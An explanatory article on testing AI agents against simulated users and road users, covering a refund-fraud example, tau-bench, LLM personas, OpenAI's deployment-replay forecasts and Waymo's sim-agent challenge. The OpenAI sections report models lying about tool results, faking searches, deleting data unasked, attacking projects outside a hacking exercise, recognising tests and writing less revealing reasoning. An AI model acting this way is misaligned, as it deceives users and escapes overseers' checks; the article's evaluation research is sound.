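# Simulated human and agent populations as test beds for AI agents before deployment

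## What a simulated population is and what it is asked to show

A simulated population is a set of artificial people or agents that developers use to test an AI system before releasing it to the public. The system, called the agent under test, may be a chatbot that handles complaints, software that drives a car or a program that sets prices. The simulated population plays its customers, the drivers around it or its competitors. Developers can run the same situation hundreds of times without mistakes harming real people. A persistent difficulty is that people change their behaviour once a new system is among them, so even a simulation that copies their present behaviour perfectly may wrongly predict what will happen after release.

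Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to decide its refund requests. The developers run the agent on last year's requests and compare its decisions with the shop's rules. Of these requests, 2% were dishonest, spread evenly over ten false stories. The agent always refuses nine of the stories and always accepts the tenth, that the parcel arrived empty. Wrongful refunds therefore make up 0.2% of requests in the test, and the shop releases the agent. Within a few weeks, some customers notice that the empty-parcel story works and tell others. If every dishonest customer now uses that story, wrongful refunds rise to 2% of requests, ten times the rate in the test, even though the agent decides exactly as it did before and no honest customer has become dishonest. If the refunds then attract more people, and dishonest requests grow to 10% of the total, wrongful refunds also rise to 10%.

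The numbers are invented, but the behaviour is realistic. In the trade publication Digiday, J. Bennett of Signifyd describes fraudsters who use language models to write waves of angry emails and chat messages, and work out what to say to make customer service give in. Signifyd sells fraud-prevention software, so his account is better treated as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens.

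The shop's test failed because last year's customers were writing to last year's staff. They told the stories that seemed likely to work on those people, and nobody could have picked a story to suit an agent that did not yet exist. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a position paper, put this in the notation of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. The usual model contains a function P(s′|s, a), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the system takes action a. Designers assume that P stays the same whatever policy π (rule for choosing actions) the system follows. Once other people can observe the policy and respond to it, P becomes P_π, a function that depends on the policy itself. Trivedi and colleagues define the resulting loss as

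Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

where J is the reward that the policy can expect, first on historical data and then among people who have responded to it. For the refund shop, let J simply be the percentage of requests that end without a wrongful refund. J_train is 99.8, J_deploy is 98 once the story has spread, and the gap is 1.8 percentage points. With dishonest requests at 10% it is 9.8 points.

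### The parts of a test bed

A test bed has four parts: the agent under test, the simulated population, an environment that holds the tools and rules, and an outcome measure. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) combines them to test customer service agents, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes it as a widely adopted benchmark. In its retail version, the environment consists of a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, 15 software tools for reading or changing the entries, and a written policy on matters such as returns. The population is one customer at a time, played by GPT-4. A language model in this role is called a user simulator, and it receives an instruction that the agent under test never sees. In one instruction, the customer is Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and "very brief", and wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair.

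When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the single correct final state and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. The score is 1 if both hold and 0 otherwise. This requires every task to have only one correct ending, so the researchers ran each instruction repeatedly and rewrote it until they found no ambiguity left. The score is therefore objective and easy to compute, but it is incomplete. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm it and still score 1. A simulated customer with a fixed goal and one permitted ending also has little room to invent a new way of getting a refund.

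Yao and colleagues also measured consistency, using pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If c of n attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k successes divided by the number of ways to choose any k attempts. The benchmark averages this over tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been only about 2% (0.61 to the eighth power), so the failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks. The average success rate doesn't show this, and it matters for the refund shop because dishonest customers will look for the requests on which the agent fails reliably.

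### Four kinds of population

The simplest population is a recording of human behaviour. In log replay, developers test the agent on this recording, which stays the same whatever the agent does. Dialogue researchers have long used fixed collections of conversations in this way. Off-policy evaluation, a related method in reinforcement learning, reweights an old system's logs to estimate how a new system would have performed. Trivedi and colleagues list extending it to people who respond strategically as an open problem.

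Agent-based models came out of social science. They simulate many individual actors who follow rules and whose interactions produce collective outcomes. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the best-known early example in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *Models of Segregation* (1969), and published it more fully in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). He placed 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order along a line. Each wanted at least four of its eight nearest neighbours to be of its own kind, and any with fewer moved to a place that met this demand. This mild preference led to exaggerated separation. Schelling concluded that individual incentives do not correspond in any simple way to collective results, and that an observer usually cannot infer motives from the overall pattern. Likewise, a simulated population in a test bed may reproduce last year's refund total even though its members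 act for different reasons than real customers do, and its predictions can then be wrong when conditions change.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning learn their behaviour by trial and error, without hand-written rules. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) cite AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft, and OpenAI Five, which learned the team game Dota 2. They add that such successes came largely in adversarial games with a clear reward. Real customers have no such clear reward, so a developer who trains simulated customers has to choose one, and a population trained only to extract money will behave differently from real customers.

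Park and colleagues instead used language models to simulate a town of 25 characters. They gave each character a one-paragraph persona (a description of a person to act out), a memory, a way of drawing conclusions from it and a way of making plans. One character started with the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Two simulated days later, 13 of the 25 knew about it, and 5 of the 12 she had invited came. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the growth of such simulations from this town to societies of a million agents. Other researchers write personas that copy specific real people.

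News of a party travelled through the town by conversation, as news of a refund trick would. But the characters were too polite and cooperative, which matters for the shop. The party's host, for example, rarely refused suggestions that did not suit her. Park and colleagues suspected the cause was instruction tuning, the training that teaches a language model to follow requests. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that language models also tend to act as an "average persona". In one number-choosing game, GPT-4 favoured 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but it chose the less popular numbers markedly less often than people did. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 recent simulation studies, and fewer than half explicitly checked whether the simulated people varied as much as real ones. This may matter little for an estimate of average satisfaction, but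 the refund trick begins with an unusual customer who tries something odd, and a population of average customers may not contain one.

The four kinds differ most in what happens after the agent under test has answered.

| Population | What determines the next move | Reaction to the agent under test | Learning from one conversation to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | The recording | None | None |
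| Rule-based agent-based model | Rules that the modeller wrote | Only where a rule provides for it | Only if the modeller wrote a learning rule |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | A policy learned from rewards | Yes | Yes, as long as training continues |
| Language models with personas | The persona and the conversation so far | Yes | Only with a lasting memory or contact with others |

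### Resemblance, response fidelity and adaptation fidelity

Simulated people can be true to life in three ways. Resemblance means they behave like real people under conditions already observed. Response fidelity means they change their behaviour as real people do when the agent under test changes. Adaptation fidelity means they discover, over repeated contact, the new strategies that real people or real rival agents would discover.

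A population can have high resemblance and lack the other two properties. Suppose the refund shop replaces its recordings with language-model customers and adjusts them until their messages match last year's in length, temper and mix of complaints, with one dishonest request in fifty. They match the old data on every comparison. The shop then brings in an agent that answers in two seconds at any hour. Real customers who are refused may close the chat and open another, because a second attempt takes almost no time. The simulated customers accept the first refusal, because they were modeled on customers for whom a second attempt meant forty minutes on hold. Their response fidelity is therefore poor despite their high resemblance.

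The developers might correct this and make the customers try again. Each customer would still begin with an empty memory and no acquaintances, so a customer who comes up with the empty-parcel story at noon would have no effect on one who arrives an hour later. The tenfold rise in wrongful refunds would therefore not appear, however many conversations the developers ran.

Resemblance is the easiest of the three to measure because the data for comparison already exist, but a user simulator can still fall short of it. *AutoSim* (2026) used a language model to play people using a conversational search system. The model wrote 37.5 words per message where real users wrote 12.8, and a classifier told the two apart with an AUC of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Better instructions changed the summary statistics, but the classifier's AUC stayed at 0.85 or above for every variant.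 A developer who checked only average message length could have wrongly concluded that the simulator resembled real users.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) divides the difference in behaviour between simulated and real users into communication style, how much information they give per turn, how they ask for clarification and how they react to errors. The reaction to errors comes closest to response fidelity, since it concerns what people do when the system fails. The paper treats evaluation errors separately, because a simulated user may also misjudge whether the task succeeded or how good the interaction felt. Scores for current user simulators cover a similar range. *MIMESIS* (2026), for example, assesses its simulators on how similar their messages are to real ones, how well their behaviour and outcomes match, and skills such as role play.

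Customers simulated by language models react to the agent within a single conversation. In a case from *EIBench* (2026), a customer demands a full refund 35 days after a purchase, when the policy allows 14, and threatens bad reviews. One model repeated the policy at every turn, and the simulated customer ended more upset than at the start. A model trained for such situations acknowledged the feeling, asked what was wrong and offered a remedy within the policy, and the customer accepted. A simulation is reactive when, as here, the simulated actors change what they do in response to the agent under test. Response fidelity also requires that real customers would have softened at the same words and to the same degree, which can only be checked by comparison with real customers.

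Simulated people mostly do not learn between conversations, by design. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) gives the simulated customer in a given task the same instruction for every model and every repetition. *CXBench* (2026) also prescribes the customer's first message, after which a fixed language model replies from a list of private facts. This makes sense because if the customers learned between trials, the second model tested would face harder customers than the first, and their scores would not be comparable. Trivedi and colleagues list comparability as a requirement for any evaluation with adaptive participants, and they find that no current approach meets all their requirements at once.

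### Three channels of adaptation

Trivedi and colleagues distinguish three channels through which a deployed system changes its own surroundings. In the behavioural channel, people adjust, as students do when they reorganise their studies around an AI tutor. In the institutional channel, organisations rewrite their rules, as universities did with honour codes and compulsory checks after plagiarism detectors arrived. In the algorithmic channel, other software adapts, as when pricing programs that learn against each other settle on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

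All three channels would affect the refund shop. Customers would share a story that gets refunds, the shop or its card company would tighten the rules on evidence, and some customers would send AI agents to argue for them. The channels also interact, since stricter rules give customers a reason to look for a new story.

The support for the three channels is uneven. The examples that Trivedi and colleagues document for the behavioural channel mostly concern skills that fade or narrow through reliance on a tool: navigation with GPS, spelling with spell-checkers, writing with auto-complete. Deliberate exploitation, the worry in the refund case, appears mainly in their other two lists, such as in the long contest between search engines and tools for raising a page's ranking. Adaptation can also help everybody, including the deployer, as when customers learn to have their order number ready. The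 paper's formal argument, that a system can do worse in use by getting better on historical data, holds only if the adaptations of others harm the system and are strong enough to outweigh its direct gains. Both conditions are plausible for refunds, where each successful trick costs the shop money and attracts imitators, but they are assumptions to check in other settings.

Simulations usually include the part of the behavioural channel that fits inside one conversation. According to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), recent customer-service benchmarks commonly combine a user simulator with tools, a database, a set of tasks and a policy that the agent must follow, so the institution's rules are fixed. Simulations include the algorithmic channel when several learning agents share an environment, as in simulated markets. Fewer simulations include institutions that respond. In one, described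 in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* by Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), language models play AI companies, funders and a regulator over 40 monthly rounds, and the regulator can step up its interventions after incidents. The consumers, in 51 segments, follow fixed rules. Dave and colleagues present their simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions, which is fair because they chose many of the rules themselves.

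Trivedi and colleagues doubt that developers can build in all three channels and simulate the whole response, because a capable system used at large scale creates situations with no precedent in the data, people react to being predicted, and the combinations of possible reactions multiply too quickly to model. These objections are weaker for the refund agent than for a system unlike any before it. Fraud against shops is old, so a developer can stock a simulation with known tricks and with customers who pass them on. The simulation would still miss tricks that nobody has thought of yet, which limits the safety claims (statements, offered with evidence, about the harm an agent will or will not cause in use) it can support.

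Four questions are therefore worth asking of any test on a simulated population, from replayed conversations to an entire market. Whom does it simulate, and from what data or rules? What, if anything, can the simulated people or agents react to, such as the last message, the agent's conduct over many weeks, or one another? What real result did the researchers compare the simulated one with? How large was the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a result in simulation and the same result with real people or in real use? The time of measurement also matters, because the refund shop's gap was zero on the day of release and 1.8 percentage points a few weeks later.

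## Recorded conversations replayed to a new model at OpenAI

OpenAI now tests new models on conversations that people had with the previous model. In June 2026 it published this method, which it calls Deployment Simulation, along with a comparison between the method's forecasts and what the models did after release.

Many of OpenAI's other safety tests consist of difficult conversations that earlier models handled badly. These tests show how well a model does on hard cases, but a model that fails a tenth of those cases may still misbehave in only a few of every 100,000 ordinary replies. Deployment Simulation is meant to estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary replies.

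### From old conversations to a forecast

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step method. The researchers draw a uniform random sample of user messages from the recent traffic of the model in use and keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, a portion they call the prefix. The candidate model, the one awaiting release, then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. For each known kind, a language model with a fixed grading instruction labels the replies, and the share it flags becomes the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

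The notation r_c(X → Y) means the rate of behaviour c when model X completes conversation prefixes from model Y's traffic. For example, r_c(5.4 → 5.2) is the rate at which GPT-5.4 shows the behaviour in conversations that people were having with GPT-5.2. The method uses r_c(X → Y) as its estimate of r_c(X), the rate when X is in real use.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The forecasts apply to only part of ChatGPT's use, because the sample left out business customers, developers who use the models through OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, and users who do not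 let OpenAI use their data.

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made the forecasts in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

### Hits and misses

Across the 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and real rates had a high correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The previous release's rates would probably correlate well too, because some misbehaviour is always common and some always rare. Predicting changes between models is a harder test. Williams and colleagues compared Deployment Simulation with a baseline called Challenging Prompts, which is built from OpenAI's difficult conversations and covers only harmful content. In 13 cases the real rate changed by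 a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%) and the baseline 7 (54%). Three of the baseline's six misses concerned extremist content, where no model answered the difficult prompts unsafely, so the baseline predicted no change.

The sizes of the forecasts were less reliable. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, gives a median error of 1.5 times, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 6.7. Some errors were far larger, as these five of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4 show.

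| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, was 21 times as common as forecast. For calculator hacking, the old rate would have been a better forecast than the simulation's.

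The main preregistered test asked whether the simulation beat that simple guess, that every rate stays as it was. If graders flag K of N real replies and the forecast rate was p, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. On average a forecaster gets the lowest score by stating the true rate. Deployment Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its mean score was slightly worse than the guess (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). Nor did either earlier version of the analysis show a significant gain.

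Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes a forecast of "no change" hard to beat. The simulation had a smaller error than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This is a fair explanation, but a developer can't know which categories changed until after release. Until then, the developer has to decide whether a forecast rise is real or an artefact of the simulation.

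The simulation scored better than estimates derived from Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047). The researchers decline to call this result confirmatory because they found and corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the researchers ran their audit for new misbehaviour on a simulated release of that model, it found the behaviour. They know of no other significant new form of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT over the period, so the evidence for the audit's sensitivity comes from one fairly common behaviour.

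### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulation treats the model differently from the real service, for example by giving it tools that respond differently. It can also fail because people bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic once they had it. The total error then splits into two factors:

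r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket keeps the model and the simulated environment the same and changes only the source of the conversations, so it measures conversation shift. The second compares a replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations with what GPT-5.4 actually did in them, so it measures how unfaithful the simulated environment is. The two effects can go in opposite directions and partly cancel.

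The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves real users, which they say they have since fixed.

The small shift in conversations is the closest the study comes to measuring how users adapt, since it includes anything people did differently with GPT-5.4. However, the real rates cover only the period between 7 and 21 days after release, and GPT-5.4 was a modest step from GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do. Conversations also drift without a new model. In the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service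 than between neighbouring models, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. The researchers conclude that prefixes should probably come from the most recent traffic.

### Does the model notice the test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, so a low rate of misbehaviour in the test could be misleading. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate instance of the model whether a conversation was a test or real traffic. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that its alignment was being tested and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how it is being overseen or graded.

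| Measure | Real traffic | Replay | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming in the reasoning | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Replayed conversations contain such cues only if the original user included them. The real conversations that the detector mistook for tests came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

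Replay scored slightly lower than real traffic on all three measures, which may be a flaw. A commenter on a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that models tend to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly. If so, replay without simulated tools looks less like a test because it leaves out some of the mishaps of real use.

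### Coding agents and public conversations

Replay is harder when the model uses tools as well as talking. A coding agent may call hundreds of tools in one task, and what it does next depends on what they return. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the tools' responses, in a test based on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

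To test realism, the researchers showed another model the real and simulated runs side by side and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The researchers had refined the prompts of both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. As a more direct check, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks and found rates of misbehaviour close to those in real internal use.

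Outsiders have no access to such records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the ChatGPT test on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered it by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts. Replaying 100,000 of these conversations gave a mean error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

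*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that old conversations brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although people had written them before that model existed. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new fault in a model if they contain situations that trigger it. However, the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories closest to tool use than for the rest. About two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

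### Use in later releases, and criticism

OpenAI now reports such forecasts in its system cards, the safety documents that it publishes with new models. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company replayed GPT-5.5 conversations to both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, and compared the two simulations so that errors common to both would largely cancel. It forecast more disallowed sexual content (0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%) and little increase in other harmful content. When it replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Checking forecasts against what happened is what set this method apart from ordinary test scores, but OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to do this fairly for its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts.

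In the same card, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent inside the company, would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size in real internal use, but called the absolute rates low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *GPT-5.6*. He read one of the rates as 0.25%, or one coding task in 400, and thought it a lower bound because users do not always discover what happened. He welcomed the move from difficult prompts to ordinary traffic, but objected to judging misalignment from the chain of thought because this favours models that hide their intentions or are unaware of what they are doing.

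His objection became stronger with the next major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and counted 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things in its reasoning, so some of the improvement may reflect what the graders could see rather than better behavior.

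Evaluation awareness had also risen. Astra's reasoning showed it in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. OpenAI repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model voiced suspicion of being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This partly addresses the worry that Astra behaved better because it suspected a test, but it may have had suspicions it did not write down. The near-perfect match between replay and real traffic in GPT-5.2's chats may therefore not hold for newer models doing agentic work.

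### What a recording leaves out

The method mostly misses rare events. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would appear on average 0.1 times in a simulation of a million, so not seeing it there is almost no evidence that it won't happen after deployment (the section on safety claims covers the statistics).

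Recorded conversations also lack situations that nobody has yet brought to the model, however large the sample. The Astra card contains an example. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether internet use was allowed, Astra attacked open-source software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. With an explicit ban, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might behave differently in reality. Replaying OpenAI staff's ordinary coding tasks would be unlikely to reveal this behaviour.

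For a test bed, the most important thing missing from a replay is the user's response to the candidate model. The replay ends when the candidate refuses a request or gives bad advice, so nobody learns whether the user would have rephrased the request, followed the advice or left. Recorded traffic has the same limit in tests of self-driving cars. The candidate also continues a conversation shaped by the old model's replies. Williams and colleagues call their method "a single-turn approximation" that may miss how user and model adapt to each other over several turns. They report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures.

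That finding is plausible for the average rate of misbehaviour per reply across ordinary traffic, which is what they measured. Most users have no reason to probe the model, and the sampled prefixes already include the later stages of long conversations. The finding is much weaker evidence about a person who tries ten wordings until one works, or who passes the successful one on to others.

Suppose the refund shop replays last year's staff conversations (Y) to its new agent (X) and measures a wrongful refund rate, r(X → Y), of 0.2%. Once the empty-parcel story has spread, the actual rate after release, r(X), is 2%. Replaying X's own conversations also gives r(X → X) = 2%, because the agent decides exactly as it did in the test. The environment adds no error, so the tenfold gap comes entirely from conversation shift. The shop can discover this only after release, because measuring r(X → X)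 requires conversations with X.

OpenAI covers part of the gap with a separate test, in which simulated users hold long, adversarial conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI explains that some problems may emerge only over many exchanges, and that the error rates in these tests do not represent ordinary traffic. Simulated users can react to the new model, unlike the people in replayed conversations, but only replay estimates how often harm will occur. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecast for emotional reliance was a third of the real rate, and this harm may well build up over a conversation. The published results do not show whether the missing user reactions or the flawed environment caused that error.

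## Simulated road users in the testing of self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars record the traffic around their vehicles, so they can test new driving software by replaying an old recording with the software in control of the car. OpenAI's replayed conversations stop after one reply, but a drive has to continue, and the recorded traffic can become unrealistic within seconds. Suppose the original car crossed a junction at 12 metres per second while another car followed 18 metres behind at the same speed. The new software instead brakes to stop at the junction, slowing by 3 metres per second every second. The car behind does not brake, because it only repeats its recorded movements. After about 3.5 seconds it hits the tested car at a relative speed of about 37 km/h, and the simulator reports a crash that almost any real driver would have avoided.

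Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, write that replayed road users look far more aggressive than real ones because nothing makes them leave their recorded path. Replay therefore tends to produce crashes that would not happen in real traffic. Drivers who follow hand-written rules, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, are too accommodating. This model is a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the closing speed. Rule-based traffic tends to hide crashes, because the other drivers may make room for a tested car that cuts in dangerously.

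### Road users learned from recordings

Many recent simulators instead learn how people drive from recordings, much as a language model learns from text. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) examines simulators whose vocabulary consists of 2,048 short pieces of movement. At each step the model takes in the map, the traffic lights and the recent movement of everyone in the scene, gives each piece of movement a probability, and draws one for each road user. The simulator moves everyone accordingly, and the model chooses again based on the new scene. If the tested car brakes, the gap to the simulated driver behind it shrinks, and that driver brakes too if the model has learned well.

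A model trained only to predict the next recorded movement makes small errors that add up, until it faces scenes unlike any in its training data. The recordings are also incomplete. A car's sensors may record the vehicle ahead braking but miss the obstacle that made it brake. Wang and colleagues argue that models trained on such data learn to stop for no reason.

### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

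Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, began a public competition in 2023 to compare simulators of road users. Entrants receive a map and about one second of recorded traffic, and must produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds, at ten steps per second, for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The test set contains 44,920 scenes.

The rules also require entrants to model the self-driving car separately from everyone else:

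p(car, others | c) = ∏ₜ π(carₜ | past, c) · p(othersₜ | past, c)

Here c is the map and the starting traffic, and π is the car's driving policy. At every step, the car and the other road users react to what has happened so far, without knowing each other's next move. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, this condition means the simulated road users could in principle be run with a new release of the car's software, which is what a developer needs from a test bed.

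Real traffic supplies only one future for each scene, so the score measures how probable that future was according to the simulator. As Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) set out in *RLFTSim*, the grader takes a quantity such as a driver's speed, sorts the values from all 32 simulated futures into a histogram with 20 bins, and finds the bin that contains the recorded value at each step. The score for that quantity is the geometric mean of the shares in those bins:

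score = [∏ₜ P(kₜ)]^(1/T)

where kₜ is the bin of the recorded value at step t, P(kₜ) is the share of simulated values in that bin, and T is the number of steps. Suppose a real driver spent half of the eight seconds in one speed bin and half in another, while the simulated drivers spent 40% of their time in the first and 10% in the second. The score is √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2. A simulator that copied the driver exactly would have 50% in each bin and still score only 0.5, which is why even the real recording falls short of 1.

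The 2025 version covers ten quantities. Four describe movement, three describe interaction with others (collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision), and three describe use of the road (leaving it, distance from its edge and running red lights). The overall result is a weighted mean. In 2023, collisions and leaving the road counted double.

| Simulated road users | 2023 version | 2025 version |
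|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their last speed and direction | 0.287 | 0.399 |
| Best learned simulator | 0.645 | 0.787 |
| The real recording, submitted as a simulation | 0.722 | 0.833 |

Waymo changed the calculation between versions, so the two columns are not directly comparable. The 0.833 ceiling is also approximate, since Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, took it from a 2024 paper. SUMO, a long-established traffic simulator with hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). Waymo announced on its *Challenges* page that it would hold no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

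The best simulators now have very similar realism scores. Four of those that Ahmadi and colleagues or Lu and colleagues list score between 0.7855 and 0.7867. Ahmadi and colleagues, who have the highest score, trained their model directly on the realism metric. They rewarded each simulated future according to how much the group's score fell without it, and gained about 0.004 over their starting model. They acknowledge that weaknesses in the metric may partly explain why scores have levelled off.

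### What a high realism score can hide

Simulated traffic can score well and still crash far too often. Wang and colleagues found collisions in about 15% of the scenes produced by three leading simulators, against 5.2% of recorded scenes. The recorded figure seems too high, since few nine-second stretches of ordinary traffic contain a crash. Using the same checks, they found traffic violations in a fifth of the recorded scenes, so errors in the tracking or the maps probably account for part of both collision rates. Even so, the simulated rate is about three times the recorded one, and a developer who uses such traffic without correction may blame the tested car for crashes that the simulated drivers caused.

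Wang and colleagues then trained a second model to judge whether each possible movement was sensible given the whole scene. They multiplied the simulator's probability for a movement by e^(βR), where R is the judge's rating and β sets its weight. Collisions fell from 15.7% of scenes to 10.8%, but the realism score also fell, from about 0.76 to 0.72. They attribute the lower realism score to the recordings, which contain unexplained stops that the judge removes. That is plausible, though a judge trained on safety rules may also remove some of real people's careless driving.

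*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares simulators trained on human driving with others trained by self-play, in which software drivers learn by driving among copies of themselves. The simulator with the highest realism score, 0.755, had a worse collision rate than the self-play drivers, which scored 0.725 after some training on human data.

Simulations should still include some collisions. Montali and colleagues point out that some drivers are distracted, and that a poor self-driving car ought to crash into some of them in simulation. Some entrants generated many futures and discarded those with collisions, which could also remove crashes that the tested car caused and make it look safer than it was.

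The score also gives little direct evidence of response fidelity. Entrants simulate the self-driving car themselves and upload finished movements rather than software, so the competition does not test how their road users respond to a car built by someone else. Montali and colleagues propose running submissions against separate driving software that the entrants have never seen. The competition also leaves out anyone who enters the scene after the start, such as a child who steps out from behind a van. Longer simulations need such arrivals, but Xiao, Feng and Yan (2026) explain in *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* that simulated road users then no longer correspond one to one with recorded ones, so the comparison breaks down. They instead compare each simulated stretch with the most similar real scenes.

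### Fatal crashes with a different driver

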